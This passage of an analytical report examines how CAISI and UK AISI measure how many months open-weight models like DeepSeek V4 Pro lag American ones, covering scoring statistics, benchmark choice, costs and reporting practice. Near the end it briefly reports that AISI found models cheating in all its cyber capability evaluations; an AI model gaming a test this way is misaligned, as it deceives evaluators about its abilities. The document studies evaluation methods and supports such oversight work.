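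Kimi K3's overall cyber score is a more extreme case, because it comes entirely from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. IRT could place K3 on the common scale from these results alone because other models had been tested on both ExploitBench and other cyber tests, so ExploitBench's tasks already had difficulties on that scale. The resulting interval is wide, and UK AISI and CAISI show it only on a chart.

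The right margin of error depends on what counts as one result. Each ExploitBench task has 16 flags that mark stages of an attack, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own program. If each of the 41 tasks counted as one success or failure, the margin on a model's ability would be at least about ±106 points. If all 656 flags were independent results, it could be as small as ±27. But the flags are not independent, since a model that runs its own code has usually already captured easier flags. The true margin probably lies between these figures.

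PortBench and ExploitBench both give partial credit, but the 1PL model CAISI describes handles only right and wrong answers, and CAISI hasn't explained how partial credit enters the fit. Statisticians have ways to handle partial credit. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) presents one that fits right-or-wrong results and fractional scores together.

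### What the confidence intervals cover

CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 ± 28 and V4 Pro at 800 ± 28. If the two errors are independent, the difference is 460 ± 40 points, which puts GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem at about 11 to 18 times V4 Pro's. The difference between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro is 199 ± 39. V4 Pro leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 ± 54 points, so those two models could be equally good. GPT-5.4 mini's own margin, ±46, is the widest in the table, which is consistent with the model having no score on one test.

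Intervals like these estimate how much a model's score might have differed on another set of tasks of the same kind. CAISI doesn't describe how it calculated them, and some of its standard errors for single benchmarks look too small to reflect that variation. On OTIS-AIME, V4 Pro's score of 97.1% has a standard error of 1.2 points. Those figures match 204 correct answers out of 210, or seven attempts at each of the 30 problems, with every attempt treated as independent.

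Repeated attempts show how reliably V4 Pro solves those 30 problems, but much less about how well it solves problems of this kind in general, because the sample is still only 30 problems. The standard error for that broader ability, called "generalized accuracy", could be as high as 3.1 points. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explains the distinction in its report AI 800-3, which uses tests of 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate generalized accuracy and its uncertainty. If CAISI's overall intervals treat repeated attempts as independent, they are too narrow.

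Even a correct interval of this kind does not account for the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out ARC-AGI-2 cuts the gap between the simple averages of Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro by about a third. If the gap in overall scores shrank by the same proportion, it would fall by about 60 points, which is more than the ±39 margin from the intervals.

The intervals also take the scaffold, the token budget and the 1PL model as given. If the scaffold suits one model badly, running more tasks will narrow the interval around a score that is too low. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% to 24% between two reports for unexplained reasons, which shows that factors like these can matter. The rise is nearly three times the standard error of 0.9 points, and the choice of tasks cannot explain any of it because both reports used the same 41 tasks.

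## From scores to months behind and relative cost

CAISI converted V4 Pro's 800 points into months by finding an earlier American model that performed about as well, which was GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. DeepSeek released V4 Pro eight and a half months later, on 24 April 2026, and CAISI reported a lag of about eight months.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lags

A *backward-looking lag* is the age of the earlier leading model that a new model matches. A *forward-looking lag* is the time until another model matches today's leader. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, because evaluators can calculate them from existing scores and release dates, whereas a forward-looking lag is unknown until another model catches up.

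*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the clearest description of the backward-looking method. For each open-weight model, Raschka takes the day its weights became public and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

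The two kinds of lag are equal only if both groups of models improve at the same steady rate. For example, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on how long a task AI models can complete to estimate that open models were about 4.4 months behind. Closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead meant they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power 4.4/5.5). Open models doubled theirs every 3.9 months, and at that rate they would need only about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' current level. If they slowed to one doubling every eight months, they would need 6.4 months, though the backward-looking lag would still be 4.4 months.

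AISI calculates the lag from past models but uses it to estimate how long defenders have to prepare. In July it acknowledged that its estimate of four to seven months could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The estimate has been reasonably accurate so far. In December AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Claude Mythos 5, which it treats as the leading closed model as of June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four to five months. This comparison covers one model on three cyber ranges, so it is only weak evidence of how long the next lag will be.

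Predictions of the date the gap will close have done worse. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* based its prediction on a chart of the gap on the Intelligence Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, Raschka used another index from the same company and found the best open-weight model three months behind.

### How many points make a month

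GPT-5.5 came out the day before V4 Pro and scored 460 points more. If GPT-5 also scored about 800 points, the best American score rose by 460 points in about eight months, or roughly 57 points a month. At that rate, a different mix of benchmarks that moved V4 Pro by 50 points relative to the American models would change its lag by nearly a month. V4 Pro's margin of error, ±28 points, equals about half a month in either direction.

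The rise behind this average was uneven. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored 999, about 200 points more than GPT-5 six months earlier, or 33 points a month. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher still eleven weeks later, a rise of about 100 points a month. V4 Pro's score falls at the start of the slower period, where 50 points correspond to about a month and a half. Opus 4.6 may not have been the top American model in February, in which case the early rise was somewhat faster.

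The lag in months depends on how V4 Pro compares with American models of similar ability, not directly on how far it is behind GPT-5.5. A benchmark on which GPT-5.5 does extremely well widens the gap in points, but the lag stays the same if V4 Pro and GPT-5 still do equally well on that benchmark.

Two models with similar overall results can also differ a lot on particular kinds of task. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro solved 74% of SWE-Bench Verified, while GPT-5 had solved 63.0% in 2025. V4 Pro was therefore probably less than eight months behind at repairing software and further behind on some other kind of task.

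Evaluators also have to choose between individual models and a trend line. Raschka compares each open model with the first closed model to reach its score, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Two scores from Epoch AI's data of May 2026 show how, if GPT-5 (150.0 points, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5 points, November 2025) serve as the reference models:

- GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9. GPT-5 had reached that level exactly eight months earlier.
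- Kimi K2.6, released 13 days later, scored 151.6. That is slightly more than GPT-5, so the first model to match it was Gemini 3 Pro, five months earlier.

A difference of 1.7 points changed the lag by three months, but the uncertainty in each score is much larger than 1.7 points. For example, Epoch AI's interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1.

CAISI instead drew straight trend lines through the scores of the leading American and Chinese models and reported that the American line tends to be roughly eight months ahead. A straight line smooths out jumps in the scores, but it assumes steady progress, and the scores of GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 suggest that progress was far from steady.

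A conversion rate from one index may not work for another index, or even for another edition of the same one. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at about 7 points and described this as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the May 2026 data, o3 and GPT-5 are 2.7 points apart, presumably because Epoch AI had added results and recalculated the scale.

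### The published estimates

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cyber ability alone. It compares Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a specialized version of Epoch AI's index. The table lists this estimate with the others. CAISI named the models that GLM-5.2 matched, and AISI named those that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, but neither gave a number of months, so the lags in those rows come from the release dates.

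| Model or group | Date of estimate | Source | Tests | Comparable earlier model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | May 2026 | CAISI, using DeepSeek's results | DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| V4 Pro | July 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| V4 Pro | July 2026 | AISI | Simulated company network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
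| V4 Pro | May 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in four fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | AISI | Simulated company network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
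| Leading open models | October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Average over several models | 3 |
| Leading open models | May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Leading open models | September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | Fitted trend | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Barry | Cyber index | Closed frontier of the time | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | Raschka | General index | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 at release of weights, 3 by December |
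| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | AISI | Three new cyber ranges | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 |

The upper end of Epoch AI's general estimates is higher than these averages. Brand, using the same index, put the gap since DeepSeek R1 at roughly three to seven months.

### Why the estimates differ

The number of months a model is behind can vary by domain. In a single CAISI report, GLM-5.2 was about two months closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. AISI's results for V4 Pro vary by at least as much within cyber, from five months behind on short tasks to more than seven on the simulated network. Seven months is a minimum because V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best hacking models when Anthropic released it. The frontier must therefore have passed V4 Pro's level before Sonnet 4.5's release.

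Open models' lag is not always shortest in cyber. Epoch AI's estimate of the cyber lag for October is longer than its estimate of the general lag for May, whereas CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than in general for GLM-5.2. The five months between Epoch AI's two estimates may explain some of the difference. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of publications, also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

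The number of months behind depends on which model is tested. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 was four months behind and V4 Pro was five. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than two months after V4 Pro came out, so a single release can change the reported gap for "open models" or "Chinese models".

The best American open-weight model was further behind than the best Chinese one. Raschka estimated that Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, and about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. This supports the suspicion that CAISI's comparison partly measures the lead of closed models over open ones. If CAISI had compared only open-weight models that week, it might well have reported a Chinese lead.

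AISI found that the cyber gap narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI's average gap for general ability widened slightly, from three months to four. Both trends could be real because they cover different abilities, but a one-month change is weak evidence of a widening gap.

CAISI's two estimates of V4 Pro's lag, two months and eight months, are for the same point in time and differ only because they use different benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar but smaller difference, with lags of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

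The definition of a match can matter as much. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 71 days behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o from that May. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* averages four benchmarks after setting the best score of the period to 100. On that scale, Llama 3.1 405B scored 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. SemiAnalysis counts DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, as the first open model to match GPT-4o, although it scored 94.1. V3 would not count as a match under Raschka's rule, which requires an equal or higher score.

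Methods based on task length avoid combining unrelated scores. Besides Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, a cyber study by Lyptus Research found open models about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. But these estimates depend heavily on the token budget. In the same study, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

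GLM-5.2's lag of about four months on cyber tasks is the best-supported figure in the table, because CAISI and AISI both matched the model with Opus 4.6 using different tasks and budgets. CAISI's figure of eight months for V4 Pro has less support from other sources as an estimate for open models in general. It is at the high end of the published range, and CAISI estimated in its next broad report that a newer Chinese model was about six months behind.

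### Which models to compare on cost

A model that is months behind may still be a good choice if it is much cheaper. CAISI's conclusions about relative cost changed between its reports. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". It based this on a comparison in which one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks, which means V3.1 cost about 54% more. The plural "models" was too broad, since the result was about a single American model.

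In May 2026, CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. The two reports don't contradict each other, because the models, prices and benchmarks had all changed between them.

CAISI excluded the American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The comparison is sensible because the difference between the two models' overall scores is within the margin of error.

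CAISI's price filter can exclude a model before anyone measures its cost per task. It would exclude a model that costs three times as much per token but needs only a quarter of the tokens, even though that model is cheaper per task. CAISI also doesn't say how large a difference in price counts as significant.

AISI chose its reference models differently and found much larger savings. It compared each open model with the earlier closed model that performed equally well on short hacking tasks.

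| Comparison by AISI | Closed model, per task | Open model, per task | Closed model's cost divided by open model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5 and V4 Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45 |

V4 Pro was therefore 98% cheaper than the American model in AISI's comparison, but only moderately cheaper, and sometimes more expensive, in CAISI's. The tasks differ, but much of the contrast probably comes from which American model each chose. The first model to reach a level of ability is often large and expensive, and smaller models match it later at a lower price. CAISI tried to compare V4 Pro with the cheapest current alternative of similar ability, which is the comparison someone choosing a model today needs. AISI's comparison is more useful for showing how much cheaper a given hacking ability has become since a closed model first had it.

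### The cost of failures

The two institutes compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. AISI was stricter and required both models to solve a task every time. This restriction prevents a weak model from looking cheap because it stops early, but it also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which users still have to pay.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Model A | Model B |
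|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Cost of each success | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| Cost of each failure | $1.50 | $2.50 |
| Total cost | $105 | $130 |
| Total cost per solved task | $2.10 | $1.63 |

Model A is 40% cheaper than model B on the tasks that both models solve. When the cost of failed attempts is included, model A costs 29% more per solved task. The failures cost more than the successes here because an agent that gets stuck may keep working until it reaches its token limit.

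In CAISI's comparison, GPT-5.4 mini and V4 Pro both scored 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, so roughly two-thirds of their attempts failed and did not affect the published cost. Because the two models succeed about equally often, counting failures would change the comparison only if failed attempts were relatively more expensive for one of them. The effect could be larger for models of unequal ability. The tasks that both models solve also tend to be easier, and relative costs may differ on hard tasks.

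CAISI left PortBench out of the cost comparison because its method could not yet handle the benchmark's partial credit, and it left out ARC-AGI-2 because GPT-5.4 mini had no score there. Of the remaining seven benchmarks, three are sets of competition mathematics problems and only two have the models work as agents, so a company that wants a coding agent will learn little from the count of five out of seven.

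### List prices and caching

The institutes calculated costs from the developers' advertised prices. CAISI hosted V4 Pro itself, so it paid for computing time, but it priced the tokens at DeepSeek's rates. AISI also used other providers for the open models and warned that real costs may vary.

An agent's cost depends heavily on the price of cached input, the text that the model re-reads on each turn. The table applies list prices to the agent from the worked example on token budgets. That agent read two million tokens, only 60,000 of them new, and wrote 40,000. The prices for GLM-5.2 come from *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, and the others come from CAISI's May report.

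| | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 | $1.40 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.0145 | $0.075 | $0.26 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 | $4.40 |
| Cost of the run with caching | $0.27 | $0.37 | $0.76 |
| Cost of the run without caching | $3.62 | $1.68 | $2.98 |

With caching, V4 Pro is the cheapest of the three, and GLM-5.2 costs nearly three times as much, although its prices for new input and output are similar. Without caching, V4 Pro is the most expensive, at more than twice the cost of GPT-5.4 mini. The order therefore depends on whether the provider offers cheap caching, and providers other than DeepSeek may not.

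Cached prices also help explain AISI's estimates for the simulated network, where Opus 4.5 cost about 71 times as much as V4 Pro for the same number of tokens. On the short tasks that both models solved, the ratio was 45. The ratio may be smaller because V4 Pro needed more tokens than Opus 4.5 to solve the same task. The share of cached tokens may also have differed.

Comparisons of price per token don't account for how many tokens each model uses to complete a task. Mozilla reports that the best open model costs 60% as much per token as the leading closed one and scores three points lower on the Artificial Analysis index. If the open model used twice as many tokens as the closed one, it would cost 20% more per task.

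On tests that consist of single questions, nearly all the cost comes from output tokens, and V4 Pro's output price is 23% below GPT-5.4 mini's. If V4 Pro cost 41% more on such a test, it must have written about 1.8 times as many tokens. Publishing the number of tokens each model used would let readers recalculate the costs whenever a developer changed its prices. It would also help organizations that run open-weight models on their own hardware, where the cost of a task depends on the machines and how heavily they are used.

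## How evaluators can report the limits of a comparison

CAISI uses three starred footnotes in its table of scores for V4 Pro to flag its relatively low SWE-Bench Verified scores, its own way of averaging ARC-AGI-2 results, and its estimated score of 32% for V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The first two stars are on the benchmarks' names and the third is on the score itself, so readers can see in the table which results have caveats.

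The table also has no ARC-AGI-2 score for GPT-5.4 mini, and no star marks the empty cell. CAISI explains the gap much further down, in a passage about costs. Its reports disclose a good deal about how it ran the tests, but some useful facts appear far from the numbers they affect, and others are missing.

### Caveats that help readers

In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI included a note directly under the chart of censorship scores. It told readers not to compare the scores with those in its September report, because it had since expanded the test. The chart included two versions of DeepSeek R1 that CAISI had already tested in September. Without the note, a reader could easily have mistaken the effect of the new questions for a change in those models.

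CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 improved on its May report. It matched GLM-5.2 with a named model and its release date (GPT-5.2, December 2025) instead of giving a number of months. It printed the developer's claims beside CAISI's own findings, so readers can see that Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while the model scored well below Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. It also added a shaded band around each trend line, explaining that the data rule out, at the 95% level, any straight line that leaves the band.

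The report's appendix on settings, on pages 19 and 20 of 21, covers hosting, numerical precision, token budgets and filters. It gives more detail on GLM-5.2 than on the American models.

### Missing scores for GPT-5

The eight-month figure for V4 Pro depends on the finding that it performs about as well as GPT-5, but the May table does not include GPT-5. In December, CAISI had published GPT-5's scores on four of the benchmarks in that table.

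| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 report | V4 Pro, May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63.0% | 74% |
| GPQA | 86.9% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97% |

V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all four tests. The settings may have changed between the reports, so the smaller differences mean little. But if the two models are level overall, GPT-5 presumably did better on other tests used in the statistical fit, such as the hacking or abstract-reasoning tasks. Readers cannot check this without GPT-5's scores on those tests. A column for GPT-5 in the May table would have shown where the two models differed.

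### Unnamed comparison models

In their preliminary assessment, UK AISI and CAISI compare Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" but do not name these models or say how many there were. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the U.S. models' average score on ExploitBench as 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

The best American model in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, Mythos Preview, scored 57.2%. The average probably includes at least one stronger model, but readers don't know which one or when it came out, so they can't convert the gap in scores into a lag in months. Readers also can't tell from an average how much the models differ. Two models that each scored 76% would have the same average as a pair that scored 57% and 95%. Kimi K3 would be 44 points behind the nearest American model in the first case and 25 in the second.

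Hiding model names makes sense in some studies. When the international network of government AI institutes tested AI agents together in 2025, it used labels such as "Model A" and "Model B" because it was studying test methods and did not want to rank models. The Kimi K3 assessment, however, did rank models. The American models also had public versions, so protecting an unreleased product doesn't obviously explain the anonymity. Developers may have asked for it in return for access without filters, but the institutes could have told readers if that was the reason.

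### GLM-5.2's two ExploitBench scores

CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives the model 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint assessment, published on 23 July, gives it 24%, or 24.4% to one decimal place. The three-point rise equals about 20 more of the benchmark's 656 flags.

Neither publication explains the change. The first reports that CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, turned on a feature called AutoNudge and allowed 300 messages per task. The joint assessment gives no message limit, number of attempts or scaffold for this benchmark, so readers cannot tell whether any of these changed.

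Chance is one possible explanation. The standard errors in the first report match those expected from three attempts per task if every flag were independent. On that assumption, chance would produce a difference this large between two separate sets of three attempts about one time in 40. But the flags within a task are linked, so the true odds could be quite different.

A change in the software is also a plausible explanation for the difference between the two July figures. When Japan's AI Safety Institute corrected how its own software handled reasoning, GLM-5.2's score rose by 3.6 percentage points, slightly more than that difference.

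The discrepancy affects the comparison with Kimi K3, which leads GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points with the second score and would lead by 10.8 with the first. The institutes needed only a footnote to explain that they had run GLM-5.2 again and what they had changed.

Reports also need a record of changes after publication. NIST's web pages for its assessments of Kimi K3 (updated 12 August), V4 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking show update dates but don't list what changed. The GLM-5.2 report has 8 July on its cover but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone edited it after the cover date. Readers can't tell whether these edits were all trivial.

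### How caveats get lost

Caveats often disappear when other people summarize a report. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's September 2025 statement introducing one report left out all of the report's warnings about method. When the Kimi K3 assessment came out, Lutnick posted that it showed the model "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". The results support this, but he did not mention that they were preliminary.

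The institutes' own summaries can also leave out the limits. In UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications, the one-sentence description of the Kimi K3 assessment reports that the model trails leading American models. The only qualification is the word "Preliminary" in the title. The description of AISI's own study of open-weight models is better because it names the two models, limits the claim to cyber and gives a range of four to seven months.

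Some journalists pass on caveats. The Decoder reported that the institutes had switched off the American models' filters and that the simulated network had no active defence. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* also reported the lack of defenders, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI had put these warnings about the network right after the result. Two articles are weak evidence, but they suggest that journalists are more likely to repeat a caveat when it appears next to the finding.

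The Decoder also made an understandable mistake about CAISI's scale, writing that 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the *probability* of solving a task. They mean a tenfold increase in the *odds*, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. Evaluators could prevent this misreading by printing an example like this under the chart.

### What the joint tests found

The network's joint exercises are the most direct official evidence of how much small choices of method affect results. The network ran the first two in November 2024 and February 2025, and published a third in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the first two showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

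In the cyber part of the third exercise, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU tested two open models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They started from the same baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) of 0.7. They then varied the settings.

One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Removing single tools or changing single prompts had no significant effect on success rates. Doubling the token limit produced almost no additional successes, but UK AISI warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and its 2026 tests did find large gains from higher token limits. Evaluators therefore need to repeat such checks with each generation of models.

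The two models ran into software bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the bugs did not necessarily cause the failures, but a score reported without mentioning them would seem more reliable than it was.

The other part of the exercise tested whether agents leak private information or help with fraud, in nine languages. Two AI models judged the agents' behavior, and they disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of cases. CAISI also uses AI graders for FrontierScience and its misuse tests, but its GLM-5.2 report doesn't include their rate of agreement with human graders. CAISI's error rate may be much lower, because marking a short science answer is easier than judging an agent's conduct, but CAISI should publish the figure.

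In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain how the network handled runs that nobody could score, for example because of a technical failure. The formula for the pass rate divides by all tasks, so an unscorable run lowers the rate, but the formula for disagreement between judges and humans leaves such runs out. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the evaluators made.

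### Official guidance

CAISI published the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. CAISI asked for comments by 31 March, but NIST's list of publications still had no final version in early December. By then, CAISI had moved on to a separate draft about measuring how much AI helps people with a task. That draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

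The third part of AI 800-2, on analysis and reporting, asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. As Princeton University researchers point out in their comment, it also suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for single test items, and it lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. CAISI released neither with its reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, although it published both reports after its draft of AI 800-2.

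The Princeton researchers want the final version to go further. They recommend reporting how much the results vary for each task, and they ran each task five times in their own study of 14 models. An agent that solves 70% of tasks may fail the same 30% every time or fail unpredictably. The score is the same, but users can plan around consistent failures much more easily.

In a companion report on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3, 19 February 2026), NIST asks evaluators to state whether a score is meant as generalized accuracy or covers only the benchmark's own questions, since two models can differ significantly on those questions but not in generalized accuracy. The report also demonstrates a regression method that estimates models' abilities and questions' difficulty, as item response theory does, and separates variation between questions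 from inconsistency on the same question.

In NIST's example, models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. One task was about tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models' results were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. A reader who saw only the averages would assume that the models handled both tasks the same way.

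The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on a list of practices in February 2026 and published fuller guidance in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way. How closely prompts and settings should match depends on the aim, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model can do. Evaluators should record each model's version, host, reasoning effort and safeguards, keep full logs, and note the settings they tried and rejected.

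The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it leaves problems specific to agent tests, such as scaffold design, to other documents. Both topics are central to CAISI's and AISI's comparisons.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion article from Canada's innovation department, ISED, deals with reporting more directly. It lists at least five things to disclose: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest matters for CAISI, whose mandate includes ensuring American dominance of international standards. The scope and context section of CAISI's GLM-5.2 report covers Z.ai's history and finances but does not mention this mandate.

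The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers who sign it, not to government institutes, but a government comparison could reasonably meet the code's standard for model evaluations. According to the network's guidance, Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter requires these evaluations to show *internal validity* (the result reflects what the evaluators meant to test, not a fault in the test), *external validity* (the result holds outside the test conditions) and *reproducibility*.

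Researchers have also proposed reporting standards, including STREAM, which sets out what developers' model reports should disclose about their evaluations. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compare STREAM with other schemes in *Evaluation Cards*. They judge that it partly covers what a report should contain, but does not cover the format for data from test runs or descriptions of the benchmarks. Their own scheme combines all three.

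They also used it to check about 102,000 published results, and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organization had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. CAISI's reports are much more complete than most developers' and leaderboards' reports, but these disagreements show why the missing settings matter.

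### A practical reporting scheme

The table sets out what a report on a comparison could include and how much of it CAISI published for V4 Pro.

| What to report | V4 Pro report |
|---|---|
| The exact question the comparison answers | An overall measure of ability, with no stated use |
| Every setting, for each model | Many for V4 Pro, few for the American models |
| Results in a common set-up and a tuned one | Common set-up only |
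| The result with each benchmark removed in turn | Not given |
| Refusals, failed runs and exhausted budgets | Not given |
| Results for each task, where safe | Not given |
| The main caveat beside the headline number | Given in part, in the second key finding |

Evaluators should start with the question, because it determines whether the models need a common set-up or one tuned to each model. They should publish the question and the list of benchmarks, with a date, before testing. The network describes a stricter version, in which evaluators also review a draft of the report before they get access to the model.

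To avoid inflating the score through tuning, the network recommends splitting the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for exploring, 70–80% for trying out prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last group until they have finished tuning. They should also put the same effort into each model and report how much time they spent.

A short table is enough to show the effect of each benchmark. The figures below use simple averages of CAISI's published scores, with equal weight for each field. CAISI would have to refit its statistical model to show each benchmark's effect on the lag in months.

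| Benchmark removed | V4 Pro's gap behind Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro's gap behind GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 20.0 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 6.1 | 15.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 8.8 | 22.7 |
| PortBench | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| FrontierScience | 8.0 | 20.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.3 | 16.8 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 7.9 | 19.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 7.5 | 20.2 |
| SMT 2025 | 7.6 | 19.9 |

V4 Pro trails both models whichever benchmark is removed, so no single test is responsible for its position. But removing several at once can change the order of V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, as reweighting these scores showed. Readers therefore still need the full list of scores alongside the table.

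Evaluators should also report failures by cause. V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini both scored 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, but one may have run out of tokens while the other gave up or submitted wrong answers. Scores also depend on whether the denominator includes runs in which the software broke. If a model solves 32 of 100 tasks and the software breaks on ten of the remaining tasks, its score is 32% with the broken runs and 36% without them.

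Evaluators should also check successes for cheating. In July, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. The joint assessment of Kimi K3, published two days later, did not mention whether the institutes had looked for cheating in the model's runs. A report should give the number of successes that evaluators rejected for cheating, even if it is zero.

### Rewriting the "8 months" headline

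CAISI's original finding was that "DeepSeek V4's capabilities lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". It introduced this with the words "CAISI evaluations indicate", but repeated the figure later without them. A better version would be:

> CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about as capable overall as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. V4 Pro was close to the best American model in mathematics but far behind it in hacking, code translation and abstract reasoning. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, it was about two months behind. CAISI ran all the models in the same simple agent software and did not measure how this affected the gap.

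The first sentence names the matching model so readers can judge the comparison. It uses the word "estimates" because the match comes from a statistical fit rather than a head-to-head test on the nine benchmarks. The next two sentences show how much the result depends on the tasks.

The margin of error does not need to be in this paragraph because it is only about half a month in either direction, whereas the choice of benchmarks changed the lag by six months. The effect of the agent software belongs in the paragraph because it could be large and CAISI has no figure for it. The token budgets, the margin of error and the table of removed benchmarks can go directly below.

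Newspapers and ministers need something shorter, which someone else will write if the institute doesn't. "DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with GPT-5 of August 2025, but gap varies widely by task" would fit in a headline. It omits the caveat about the software but keeps the one about the choice of tests, which has the largest known effect.

### The costs of fuller reporting

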